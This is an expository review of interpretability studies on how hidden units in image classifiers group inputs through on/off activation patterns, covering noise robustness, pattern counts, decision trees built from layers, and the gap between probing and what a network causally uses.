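### How much of Venter's conclusion survives

Venter's first two reasons concern only the sizes of the sets, so they do not depend on the Jaccard index. They support the narrower conclusion that a typical deep unit's sample set is of little use for sorting the inputs within a class. If a unit is on for every image of a seven, its set cannot separate the sevens with a crossbar from those without one. If it is on for 95 percent of the sevens, its state can provide at most 0.29 bits about any such distinction, compared with at most one bit for a unit that is on for half of them.

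The third reason adds little to the first two. The large sets must have nearly the same members because of their size, so the overlap does not show that the units have the same function. Two units that are on for every zero may respond to different sets of other digits, and Venter's comparison could not detect this because it used one digit at a time. Their outputs may also differ in strength, and their outgoing weights may push the final scores in opposite directions.

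The conclusion is also weaker for the first few layers, where many units are on for only part of a class. Their sets divide the class, but the sizes and overlaps of the sets cannot show whether the members of each part have anything recognisable in common. To find out, one would have to examine the images or know in advance what kinds of input the class contains.

### Units that separate clean images from corrupted ones

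Studies of noisy training data meet this requirement, because the experimenters decide which inputs to corrupt. Theunissen and colleagues extended their 2019 conference paper in 2020 with more random starting points, finer steps in the noise level and a third data set, KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. They corrupted each training image with a fixed probability in one of three ways:

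- They replaced its label with a wrong one chosen at random.
- They replaced its pixels with random values that had the same mean and spread.
- They rotated it by 90 degrees and inverted its brightness.

In the second and third cases, the image kept its label, so the class "seven" contained both normal sevens and images that looked nothing like them.

Of the 297 networks, 293 classified every training image as labelled, including the corrupted ones, and the other four came very close. Wrong labels increased the error on clean test images in proportion to the noise. Corrupted pixels had almost no effect until too few clean images were left to learn from. Summarising both noise studies, Haasbroek and Davel wrote that networks could tolerate noise levels of up to 90 percent without harm.

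To see how the networks managed this, Theunissen and colleagues examined what each unit's set contained. For each unit and class, they calculated a score called polarisation:

polarisation = 2 · |½ − c/n|

Here n is the number of images in the class that turn the unit on, and c is how many of those are corrupted. An even mixture of clean and corrupted images scores 0, a set with nine clean images for every corrupted one scores 0.8, and a set of only one kind scores 1. The average scores were high, especially when random values had replaced the pixels. Theunissen and colleagues conclude that units tend to be on for either clean or corrupted images. Wrong labels produced lower scores in the early layers, which is unsurprising because a mislabelled digit still looks like a digit.

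A unit can score high without separating clean images from corrupted ones. If a fraction r of the images is corrupted, a unit that is on for every image scores |1 − 2r|, which is 0.8 when r is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero only when r is 0.5. A set with a single member always scores 1, and it counts as much in the average as a set with thousands. The clearest evidence therefore comes from large sets in networks trained on about half clean and half corrupted images. Theunissen and colleagues plot the first-layer sets of one such network, which has three hidden layers of 100 units. The share of corrupted images in these sets differs between units.

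The small effect on test accuracy fits their explanation. If the units that respond to corrupted images stay off for clean ones, what those units learned cannot affect how the network classifies a clean test image. Wrong labels do more harm because a clean test image also activates units that learned from mislabelled images of the same kind.

Theunissen and colleagues also measured how closely the members of a set match the unit's weights. In a unit without a bias, the weighted sum depends on the angle between the list of weights and the list of incoming values, and the unit is on when this angle is less than 90 degrees. The average cosine of the angle was generally higher in later layers, so the values that reach a deep unit are more alike across the members of its set. Networks trained with wrong labels reached high cosines in later layers than networks trained on clean data, while those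 trained on random pixels reached them in earlier layers.

These results show that a single set can divide a class that contains very different kinds of input. A rotated seven with inverted brightness has little in common with an upright one, whereas ordinary sevens differ only in details such as slant or a crossbar. Theunissen and colleagues argue that networks handle natural variation within a class in the same way, but they measured only the separation between clean and corrupted images.

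### Differences in strength within a class

A sample set doesn't record how strongly each member activates the unit, so it can hide differences within a class. Researchers at the Université catholique de Louvain have instead studied units by tracking the weighted sum z.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units. For 30,000 images and a set of randomly selected units, they repeatedly recorded whether a higher output from the unit would increase or reduce the error. For most images, the direction of this effect hardly changed during training, and the images fell into two groups of roughly equal size. Training thus steadily pushed each unit to raise its output for one group and lower it for the other, as if the unit were a two-class classifier.

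These two groups differ from the sets of inputs that turn the unit on and off. By the end of training, a ReLU unit separated the two groups much more accurately among the images that turned it on than among the others. This follows from the update rule, since only members of the sample set can change a unit's incoming weights. Within that set, the unit sorts the images by the strength of its response.

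In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer tested whether this sorting also distinguishes different kinds of input within a class. They generated inputs with 500 features from 30 hidden patterns, each with five active features, and added random noise. They grouped the patterns into two classes and used only the class as the training label. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units without a bias.

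In each unit that Peiffer and colleagues examined, patterns of a class that already produced a high average z moved higher during training, and those with a low average moved lower. They call this effect "winner-take-most". In some units, two patterns from the same class ended up further apart than patterns from different classes. The effect occurred only in the class for which a higher output from the unit reduced the error.

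The unit's sample set would show only part of this. If one pattern has an average z of 6 and another an average of 1, most inputs of both kinds turn the unit on, so the set contains both. If the second pattern's average falls below zero, most of its inputs leave the set, and the on/off states show the difference too.

Peiffer and colleagues trace the effect to difficult inputs, which noise has made similar to the other class. As the network learns the easy inputs, the difficult ones account for a growing share of the error, and from about the sixth pass through the data they dominate the weight changes. If many of a pattern's inputs turn a unit on, the unit can keep responding to that pattern despite these changes, because those inputs reinforce one another. If few do, the unit responds to the pattern less and less, and other units have to classify it. The random starting weights determine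 which patterns each unit ends up responding to.

The effect disappeared when the network had no ReLU or only one hidden unit, and when the data contained less noise. In these cases, the units separated the two classes without distinguishing the patterns within them, and accuracy fell to about 80 percent.

These experiments used artificial data and a single hidden layer, and examined the units with the largest outgoing weights. So they do not establish that the deep units in Venter's network, which are on for nearly a whole class, also rank its members by kind. Peiffer and colleagues cite related evidence from more standard networks, a 2021 study in which Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer measured how strongly single units distinguish subclasses within a class. Networks whose units distinguished subclasses more strongly tended to generalise better, across variations in depth, learning rate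 and other training choices.

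## What the groups formed by a whole layer look like

A deep unit in these networks is on for nearly all images of a class or nearly none of them. If every unit in a layer were on for exactly all or none of them, all images of a class would produce the same activation pattern in that layer. But with 100 units in a layer, small exceptions can add up to many different patterns, so one has to count the patterns themselves.

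### Perplexity

Davel and colleagues describe the patterns of one class in one layer with a single number, the perplexity. If the class has N inputs and n of them produce a given pattern, then

H = −Σ (n/N) · ln(n/N)

perplexity = e^H

where the sum covers all the patterns that occur. H is an entropy, but the uncertain outcome is now the pattern of an input whose class we already know, and the logarithm is natural. The perplexity is 1 if all the inputs share one pattern and N if each input has its own.

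Suppose a class has eight inputs. Four share one pattern, two share another, and the remaining two each have their own. Then H = ½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ¼ ln 8 ≈ 1.21, and the perplexity is about 3.4, although there are four distinct patterns. Rare patterns add little to the perplexity. If 901 of 1,000 images share a pattern and the other 99 each have their own, there are 100 distinct patterns but the perplexity is only about 2.2.

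Davel and colleagues measured perplexity on test images, about 1,000 per class. In the first two layers of large enough networks, perplexity was almost equal to the number of images in the class, so nearly every image had its own pattern. In the later layers, it was very close to 1. Perplexity fell more sharply in wider networks and more gradually for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST. It fell at a similar depth in all networks that were deep and wide enough, so additional layers mostly passed on a pattern that had already formed.

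Narrow networks had lower perplexity in their early layers, even though just 20 units allow 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns. They also made more errors on test images. Davel and colleagues suggest that wider networks represent the inputs in a way that generalises better.

They take a perplexity near 1 to mean that the patterns have become fully class-specific. Perplexity alone cannot establish this, because it is computed for one class at a time. If all examples of the digits 0 and 1 produced the same pattern, both classes would have a perplexity of 1. One also has to check whether different classes share patterns.

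### Distinct patterns among 55,000 digits

Mouton and Davel, who needed the patterns to build decision trees, ran both checks on training images. The table gives their counts, averaged over three training runs, for MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Layer | Distinct patterns | Patterns with at least 100 images | Patterns with at least 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 0 | 0 |
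| 2 | 52,265 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 26,357 | 27 | 0 |
| 4 | 5,236 | 80 | 10 |
| 5 | 900 | 62 | 14 |
| 6 | 342 | 39 | 17 |
| 7 | 161 | 32 | 13 |
| 8 | 138 | 25 | 17 |
| 9 | 187 | 34 | 13 |
| 10 | 196 | 32 | 15 |

The number of patterns falls by a factor of almost 400 between layers 1 and 8, then rises slightly. Layer 10 has 15 patterns with at least 1,000 images each and 181 rarer ones. Mouton and Davel's summary that the deepest layers have one or two patterns per class is therefore true only of the most common patterns.

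The common patterns contain most of the images. Layer 7 has 129 patterns with fewer than 100 images each, so together they contain at most 12,771 of the 55,000 images. The other 32 patterns therefore contain more than three quarters of the images.

### Patterns that two classes share

In the MNIST networks with 100 units per layer, no pattern occurred in more than one class. This is expected in the first layer, where almost every image has a unique pattern, but it is informative in the deep layers, where thousands of images share a pattern. Fashion-MNIST networks of the same width had a few patterns that occurred in more than one class in the first layer, and almost none from the third layer on. Narrower networks had many such patterns in the first layer and fewer in deeper layers.

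Mouton and Davel inspected the images behind some of these shared patterns, using the fifth layer of two narrow networks with ten hidden layers. The MNIST network had 20 units per layer and the Fashion-MNIST network had 40. They found three situations:

- A few odd images share the main pattern of another class. Four strangely written fives had the same pattern as 3,221 threes, and one shirt had the same pattern as 2,189 pairs of trousers.
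- A few odd images share a pattern with a small part of another class. One seven had the same pattern as 45 ones.
- Odd images from different classes share a pattern with each other, as two twos and two threes did.

Mouton and Davel add that many cases are less clear-cut, and they think visual overlap between classes is a large part of the cause.

Both networks classified all their training images correctly, including the four fives. These fives and the 3,221 threes switch on the same units in layer 5, so later layers can distinguish them only by the strength of those units' outputs. A pattern sample set can therefore include inputs that the network classifies differently.

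### Many small sets and a few large ones

Venter examined the pattern sample sets of each class separately in an MNIST network of the same shape, starting at layer 5, where the number of sets begins to fall steeply. The table shows how many sets of each size there were for zeros and threes.

| Layer | Zeros: 1 image | Zeros: 2 to 100 | Zeros: over 100 | Threes: 1 image | Threes: 2 to 100 | Threes: over 100 |
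|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,013 | 582 | 2 | 2,340 | 708 | 0 |
| 6 | 528 | 295 | 7 | 793 | 376 | 6 |
| 7 | 245 | 228 | 12 | 463 | 316 | 6 |
| 8 | 188 | 199 | 14 | 108 | 95 | 6 |
| 9 | 123 | 97 | 10 | 97 | 90 | 8 |
| 10 | 78 | 72 | 9 | 181 | 180 | 13 |

Single-image sets are the most common in nearly every row. Some images have a unique pattern in more than one layer, which Venter takes as a sign that the network distinguishes them from the rest of their class.

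Venter's network had far more patterns than Mouton and Davel's. In layer 7, the zeros, threes, sixes and nines alone formed 1,658 sets, compared with an average of 161 patterns for all ten classes in Mouton and Davel's networks. This is probably because Venter used plain stochastic gradient descent, which generally raises perplexity according to Davel and colleagues, while Mouton and Davel used Adam. The studies also differed in other settings, such as batch size. The number of patterns therefore depends on more than the data and the shape of the network.

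The figures for sixes and nines come from an appendix table that labels them as zeros and threes, although its caption refers to a plot of sixes and nines. The layer 9 counts for nines are also identical to those for threes, so one row may be a copying error.

### Do the large sets hold most of a class?

According to Venter, the largest few sets in each layer contain more images than all the others combined. Venter lists the sizes of all sets with more than 100 images for three digits in layer 7, so the claim can be checked there. git-disl's *MNIST Dataset*, a page of statistics on the images, lists 5,923 zeros, 6,131 threes and 5,918 sixes among the 60,000 standard training images. Venter trained on 55,000 images, so the class totals below are these numbers multiplied by 55/60.

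| Digit | Estimated images in the class | Sets over 100 | Images in those sets | Share of the class | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,429 | 12 | 2,538 | 47% | 637 |
| Three | 5,620 | 6 | 1,610 | 29% | 486 |
| Six | 5,425 | 6 | 4,765 | 88% | 3,158 |

Venter does not say how the 5,000 validation images were chosen, but a random choice would hardly change these shares. In layer 7, the claim is true for sixes, mainly because of one very large set, but false for zeros and threes. In layer 5, no set of threes had more than 100 images.

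The claim becomes true for threes one layer later, in layer 8. Venter gives the sizes of four of the six large sets of threes in that layer, which together contain 4,403 images, or about 78 percent of the class. A class can thus become concentrated in a few patterns from one layer to the next, and this happens at different depths for different classes.

Many sets contain a single image, but together they hold only a small share of the images. In layer 7 they account for about 5 percent of the zeros, 8 percent of the threes and 2 percent of the sixes. Most images outside the large sets belong to sets of intermediate size, which have about ten images on average.

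### Core units and variation units

Venter counted 34 core units for zeros in layer 7, 36 for threes and 43 for sixes. In addition to these, each large set of zeros has only one to five variation units, and each large set of threes or sixes has only one to three. Any two of the twelve large sets of zeros therefore differ in at most nine of the layer's 100 units. The number of core units grows with depth at first, then levels off and falls slightly in the last layers.

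Venter proposes that core units represent what the members of a class have in common and variation units represent what distinguishes groups within it, and later examined this idea with relevance maps. The counts show only that the large groups have nearly the same units on.

Venter also does not say whether the core counts include sets of 100 or fewer images, which were left out of the comparison of patterns in layer 7. By definition, a core unit must be on in every pattern of the class, including those of single odd images.

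Among the sixes, the sets with 148 and 544 images each have one variation unit. These must be two different units, because otherwise the two patterns would be identical. So no unit outside the core is on in both sets, and the 43 core units are exactly the units that all six large sets share. If the count covered every pattern, then all 43 units must also have been on in every small set, including the 88 that contain a single image. The same reasoning allows at most one exception for zeros and one for threes.

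This is possible, but it would be surprising for images unusual enough to have their own pattern. More likely, Venter counted the core units from the large sets only. The 36 core units for threes would then describe what 29 percent of the class has in common, and fewer than 36 might meet the formal definition.

### One flipped unit and one odd image

An image falls in a different group if even one unit changes state. Suppose each of the 100 units in a layer has a usual state for a class and departs from it for 1 percent of the class's images, independently of the other units. Each unit is then 99 percent consistent, but only 37 percent of the images (0.99¹⁰⁰) have the usual pattern, with every unit in its usual state. Another 37 percent differ from that pattern in one unit, and these images are spread over 100 patterns. If the exceptions instead fall on the same few unusual images, a much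 larger share of the class has the usual pattern. A large number of patterns can therefore come from real differences between images or from many small, unrelated exceptions.

Two images can also fall into different groups because the flipped unit outputs 0 for one and 0.001 for the other, a difference that hardly affects the later layers.

Core units are just as sensitive. A unit that is on for 5,428 of 5,429 zeros is not a core unit, and adding images to the data can only reduce the number of core units. Relaxing the definition to require that a unit be on for, say, 99 percent of the class would show that being a core unit is a property of single units. A unit is on in every pattern of a class exactly when its class sample set contains the whole class, so one can find the core units without computing any patterns. They are the deep units with the largest sample sets, which Venter had found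 unhelpful when studied individually.

The cut-off of 100 images affects the results too. Venter chose it for simplicity and suggests that future studies examine sets of other sizes. With a cut-off of 500, layer 7 would keep one large set of zeros and two of sixes, but none of threes. The share of a class that a fixed cut-off represents also depends on the amount of data, since 100 images are about 2 percent of a class in the training data but about 10 percent in the test data.

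Some recent work still relies on exact patterns. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, collect every pattern a class produces and write a polynomial for each pattern it never produces. For two units, the polynomial for the pattern 10 is x₁(1 − x₂), which equals 1 for that pattern and 0 for the other three. A new input passes the test for a class if all the class's polynomials equal zero, which means the class has already produced its pattern.

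Yerrapati and colleagues give a proof that an input passes this test exactly when the network assigns it to the class. The result holds only if the collection is complete and no pattern belongs to two classes. The second condition can fail within a single layer, as it does for the four fives that share a pattern with 3,221 threes. Yerrapati and colleagues, however, define their patterns over the whole network.

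They also argue that the collection stops changing once it is built from enough of the class's training images, no matter which ones. But if one image has a pattern that no other image shares, leaving it out changes the collection, so "enough" would mean the whole class. In layer 7 of Venter's network, 245 zeros each had such a pattern.

### Grouping by similar patterns

One remedy is to group inputs whose patterns are similar rather than identical. The usual measure of similarity is the Hamming distance, the number of units whose states differ. For example, the patterns 10110 and 10100 have a distance of 1.

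*Runtime monitoring* means checking a network's inputs while it is in use. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that stores the training patterns of each class and all patterns within a chosen distance of them. It gives a warning if a new input's pattern lies outside this enlarged set. In a layer of 100 units, each pattern has 100 neighbours at distance 1 and 4,950 at distance 2. The data structure that stores the patterns has a practical limit of about 200 units, so in wider layers the monitor can track only the units that matter most for the output.

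Two more papers use this distance. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proposes it for clustering inputs, as part of a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) scores two inputs by the share of hidden units whose states agree. It uses the score to find training examples whose labels are most likely to affect a given prediction, expecting similar patterns to lie in similar linear regions.

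In layer 7 of Venter's network, this score would be at least 0.91 for any two of the twelve large sets of zeros. A tolerance of nine units would merge them all. This would remove many accidental divisions, but also the differences that variation units are supposed to describe. A small tolerance can have the same effect if a method links neighbours into chains. With a tolerance of one unit, such a method would put the patterns 000, 100, 110 and 111 in one group because each differs from the next by one unit, even though 000 and 111 differ in all three.

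*Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead compares the sequences of patterns that two inputs produce from layer to layer. Two inputs can count as similar even if they share patterns in only some layers.

Other methods cluster the units' output values instead of their on/off states. A change from 0 to 0.001 in one unit then hardly affects the grouping, while a large change does. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) cluster each layer separately with k-means, which assigns each input to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. They then record the sequence of clusters that an input passes through, which they call a decision path.

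The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and was 99.25 percent accurate on test images. The analysis used 30 clusters for the second layer and 15 for the third. Four paths through these clusters covered 97.3 percent of the zeros, with between 22 and 27 percent of the class in each, and their average images showed four ways of writing a zero. Rare paths contained unusual digits, such as the 0.14 percent of images classified as zeros that passed through a cluster consisting mostly of sixes.

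This result is much simpler than Venter's 485 sets of zeros in layer 7, but the networks differ, and the number of clusters limits how complicated the result can be. Thirty clusters for ten digits is only three per digit on average, and a larger number might have divided the four writing styles further. İrsoy and Alpaydın acknowledge that too few clusters force different inputs together and too many create unnecessary divisions. They recommend starting with a large number.

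*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups and does not need the number of clusters in advance. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, keep k-means. To choose the number of clusters, they train a separate model to predict the network's output from the path alone, and select the smallest number beyond which that model's agreement with the network stops improving.

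Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measure how stable the paths are. When they added random noise to the images in a task with five hair colours, on average 96 percent of the cluster assignments along a path stayed the same. Another measure, purity, is the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path. Purity can mislead if there are many groups. In the first layer of Mouton and Davel's wide networks, for example, grouping images by exact pattern would give a purity of 100 percent because almost every image has a pattern of its own.

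To test whether the groups reflect what a network has learned, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained one to distinguish cats from dogs in images with an added coloured patch, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. Accuracy was 96.5 percent with these patches and 54 percent when the patch colours were random. Nearly all of 10,000 images followed one of three paths. Of the 4,578 images on the first path, all but two had a blue patch. Of the 4,572 on the second, all but about five had a red one. The 847 images on the third had mixed patch colours and showed about equal numbers of cats and dogs.

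Patch colour separates the first two paths. From the class labels alone, they would look like a dog group and a cat group, because about 99 percent of the images in each path belong to one class. Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew to check the colours because they had added the patches, whereas a user looking for an unknown shortcut would have to notice it among the images in each group.

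## How well on/off states predict the class, one unit at a time and together

In the deep layers of the wider networks, patterns of on/off states almost never occur in more than one class, so they carry a lot of information about an input's class. The amount one can recover depends on how many units one reads at once.

### Two scores for a single unit

The predictability score of Haasbroek and Davel runs from class to unit: it is one minus the entropy, in bits, of the unit's state given the class. Their second score, informativeness, runs from unit to class:

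informativeness = 1 − H(class | state) / log 10

H(class | state) is the average entropy that remains in the class once we know the unit's state. The divisor is the largest value this entropy can take with ten classes. Haasbroek and Davel leave out units that are always on or always off.

An on/off state has an entropy of at most one bit, so knowing it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about the class. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits, so the informativeness of a single unit cannot exceed 1/3.32 (log 2 / log 10), or about 0.30. The same limit applies to the answer to any yes-or-no question about an image, regardless of how networks learn.

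Suppose a unit is on for every image of one class and for no others. If it is on, we know the class. If it is off, which happens nine times in ten, nine classes remain, with an entropy of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.9 × 3.17 = 2.85 bits, so the unit removes 0.47 of the 3.32 bits and its informativeness is 0.14. A unit that is on for exactly five classes always leaves five possibilities, or 2.32 bits. It removes one bit, so its informativeness is 0.30, which is the limit.

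| The unit is on for | Predictability | Informativeness | Best accuracy from its state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of one class, none of the others | 1 | 0.14 | 20% |
| All of five classes, none of the others | 1 | 0.30 | 20% |
| 99% of every class | 0.92 | 0 | 10% |

The last column is the same for the first two units because two states allow only two different guesses. A unit that is on only for zeros is more useful for identifying zeros than one that is on for zeros and four other digits, but the scores don't reflect this difference.

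Predictability also limits how much can be learned from a unit's state about differences within a class, because one minus the score is the average entropy of that state within a class. For example, if a unit is on for 99 percent of the sevens, its state can provide at most about 0.08 bits of information about whether a seven has a crossbar. Predictability is higher in deeper layers, so the average deep unit is less able to separate members of a class, which agrees with Venter's conclusion from the sizes of the sets.

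During training, average informativeness rose in every layer and then fell slightly. Haasbroek and Davel's curves are averages over a layer, so they do not show whether a few units come close to the limit or how informative the units are together. For example, if ten units are each on for a different class, each unit's informativeness is only 0.14, but their combined states identify the class without error. Ten copies of one of those units have the same average, but together they are no more informative than a single copy.

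### Adding up the evidence from a layer

Davel and colleagues had already measured what the units of a layer supply together. They treated each unit as a separate classifier that estimates how likely its current state would be for each class, and they made this estimate in three ways:

- The discrete version uses only the on/off state. If the unit is on, the estimate for a class is the share of that class's training images that turn the unit on. If it is off, the estimate is one minus that share.
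- The continuous version uses the weighted sum z and a smooth curve fitted to the values of z that the unit produced for each class in training.
- The combined version uses the discrete estimate when the unit is off and the continuous one when it is on.

For each class, they then multiplied the estimates from all the units in the layer, and they chose the class with the highest product. Suppose unit 1 is on for 90 percent of the zeros and 20 percent of the ones, and unit 2 is on for 60 percent of the zeros and 30 percent of the ones. If an image turns on only unit 1, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for zero and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for one. If the two classes are equally common, the estimated probability of a zero is 0.36/0.50, or 72 percent.

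Multiplying treats the units as independent, and Davel and colleagues say that they ignore any dependence. The discrete classifier therefore cannot use class information that lies only in combinations of unit states. In the example with eight inputs and two units, where the class depends on whether the units agree, each unit is on for half of each class. Both classes always receive the product 0.5 × 0.5, so the method can only guess, although the activation pattern determines the class. If the discrete classifier works on a trained layer, then one can recover the class information from the sizes of the units' class sample sets by adding up the evidence from many units.

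On/off states predicted the class well in deep layers. In a Fashion-MNIST network with six hidden layers of 100 units, the three classifiers had nearly the same accuracy in the later layers. By the end of training, they matched or slightly exceeded the network's own accuracy. Using both kinds of information gave the combined classifier no advantage there.

The three classifiers differed in the first layer, where the combined classifier was more accurate than the other two. In networks with few layers, their accuracies never fully converged. Narrow layers reduced accuracy early in the network, most of all for the discrete classifier, which then has fewer on/off states to use. The continuous classifier was less accurate than the discrete one during the first weight updates of training. On MNIST, the three accuracies converged in an earlier layer, apart from one unexplained low result for the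 discrete classifier in a network with 20 units per layer.

Davel and colleagues also tested a network with seven hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units. The discrete classifier again performed well, but the continuous one was slightly better in the deeper layers. A sigmoid unit has no natural off state, so a cut-off at 0.5 may discard a little useful information.

Later work found similar results in other kinds of network by comparing whole on/off patterns. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, classified images by a vote among the training images with the most similar patterns. This method was 98.6 to 99.5 percent accurate with patterns from five convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Almost every training image had its own pattern, so the method depended on similar patterns rather than identical ones.

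In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the same kind of vote using only the last hidden layer. Their main comparison covered 540 large networks, with three designs, four activation functions and three image data sets. The vote was about as accurate as the networks themselves. In shallow or narrow networks, the vote was clearly less accurate, which agrees with what Davel and colleagues saw in narrow layers.

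### Decision trees from activation patterns

A vote among thousands of images, or a product of a hundred estimates, is hard to follow. Mouton and Davel wanted a description that a person could read, so they turned each layer into a decision tree:

1. They passed the training images through the network and recorded each image's activation pattern in the chosen layer.
2. They listed the distinct patterns and labelled each one with the class of its images, or with the majority class if it had several.
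3. They could then drop every pattern with fewer images than a chosen threshold.
4. They trained a tree on the remaining list with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly splits the data by the state of whichever unit is most useful.
5. To classify a new image, they passed it through the network up to that layer and gave its pattern to the tree.

The table shows the results for MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units, averaged over three training runs. A dash means that no pattern passed the threshold.

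| Layer | Splits, all patterns | Test accuracy | Splits, at least 100 images | Test accuracy | Splits, at least 1,000 images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,682 | 89.60% | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1,341 | 95.67% | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 184 | 97.47% | 6 | 61.05% | – | – |
| 4 | 33 | 97.77% | 9 | 94.79% | 7 | 75.58% |
| 5 | 14 | 97.85% | 9 | 96.41% | 9 | 92.08% |
| 6 | 10 | 97.84% | 9 | 96.88% | 9 | 96.65% |
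| 7 | 9 | 97.85% | 9 | 97.29% | 9 | 95.67% |
| 8 | 9 | 97.85% | 9 | 97.41% | 9 | 96.03% |
| 9 | 9 | 97.78% | 9 | 97.48% | 9 | 96.87% |
| 10 | 9 | 97.81% | 9 | 97.28% | 9 | 95.75% |

The networks of this width classified 97.8 to 98.2 percent of test images correctly. Trees built from all patterns classified every training image correctly in every layer, but this means little in the first layer, where almost every image has its own pattern and a tree with thousands of splits can memorise them.

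A tree with no splits has one end point and each split adds one more, so a tree needs at least nine splits to separate ten classes. From layer 7 on, the trees have this minimum size and use at most nine of the layer's 100 units. The accuracies for layers 3 and 4 are low because a tree with seven splits has only eight end points, so it can predict at most eight of the ten digits.

In layer 10, a threshold of 1,000 images left an average of 15 patterns, and trees built from those patterns alone were still 95.75 percent accurate on test images. Removing rare patterns lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and did not make these trees smaller, since they already had only nine splits. The threshold is more useful in layer 5, where the full tree contains extra tests for a few unusual images.

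Mouton and Davel show one tree from layer 10 in detail. It first tests unit 66, which is on only for zeros, and if that unit is off, the tree tests unit 20. So at least one unit in this layer has a sample set that identifies a class. Several other units in the tree are on for more than one digit.

CART selected unit 66 for the first test, but it is not necessarily the most informative unit. CART selected splits by the Gini index, the probability that two randomly drawn members of a group belong to different classes. For ten equally weighted classes the index is 0.9. A unit that is on for all of some classes and none of the others lowers the average index to 0.8, whether it is on for one class or for five. Both units therefore score the same, although the informativeness of the one that is on for five classes is twice as high. Many deep units divide the classes this cleanly, so several trees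 could have fitted the same layer equally well.

### Accuracy is not agreement

Mouton and Davel acknowledge that the trees only approximate the network's decisions, but argue that the similar accuracies show the trees closely mimic its external behaviour. However, two classifiers can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different images. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) distinguishes fidelity, a tree's agreement with the network's predictions on unseen data, from accuracy, its agreement with the true answers.

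A model can imitate a network's outputs closely and still predict the true values much less well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *"Faithful to What?"*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model accounted for 92 percent of the variation in those outputs but only 67 percent of the variation in the actual costs. The network itself accounted for 87 percent of the variation in costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78 percent.

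The networks used for the trees classified every training image correctly, so on those images a tree's accuracy is the same as its agreement with the network. The trees built from all patterns agree with the network completely. Those built from 15 patterns agree on 97.97 percent of the images and differ on about 1,100.

On test images, the accuracies of the network and the tree only set limits on how often the two agree. If the network is right on 98 percent of images and the tree on 97.8 percent, they must agree on at least 95.8 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, where both are right on about 88 percent, agreement could be as low as 76 percent. The uncertainty is greatest for the images that the network gets wrong. A tree could be as accurate as the network without reproducing any of its errors, which are often what people most want to explain.

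Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard for simple rules that stand in for a network. They studied large pretrained networks that fill in missing labels in a table. A rule had to meet four conditions:

- Its probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
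- It agrees with the network case by case, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa is the rate of agreement corrected for chance.
- It still holds when the experimenters preserve only the parts of the network that the rule names.

The deep MNIST trees built from all patterns would pass the accuracy condition. They would also pass the agreement condition, because 95.8 percent agreement on ten equally sized classes gives a kappa of about 0.95. Mouton and Davel did not attempt anything like the last condition. Testing it for a tree with nine splits would mean keeping the units the tree splits on, disabling the rest of the layer, and checking whether the network still makes the same predictions.

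Biloš and colleagues make no claim about the network's internal computation, even for rules that meet all four conditions. They value the rules because the rules lead to testable predictions. One rule describes a network as taking a weighted vote over similar rows of the table. If that description is right, wrong labels on the most heavily weighted rows should mislead the network, and they did. Correct predictions could also give us reason to trust a decision tree, for example if it predicted which altered digits the network would misread.

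### Information that a network holds but does not use

The layer classifiers and the trees are probes, separate models trained to read a property from a network's hidden units. Davel and colleagues say that neither the units nor the layers use the estimated probabilities directly. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the network may not use it.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), an early demonstration, describes networks trained on a language task in which one property of the text varied at random and was useless for the task. A probe could still read the property from the networks well above chance. One possible reason, given in the 2026 interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

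Activation patching tests what a network uses by copying internal values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied it to a vision transformer, a network that keeps a separate list of values for each patch of an image. The network counted one to ten objects without error. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy from a single patch containing an object, but replacing that patch's values did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet replacing the values could change the answer from one to two.

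Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found a similar gap in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. A probe was best at reading the expertise of the model's conversation partner at layer 8, with 79 percent accuracy against a chance level of 25 percent. Patching that information into layer 8 had almost no effect on the final layer, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a full effect. Patching it into layer 36 scored 0.86. These results come from one model and 28 synthetic conversations, and a change made closer to the final layer has fewer layers in which to fade.

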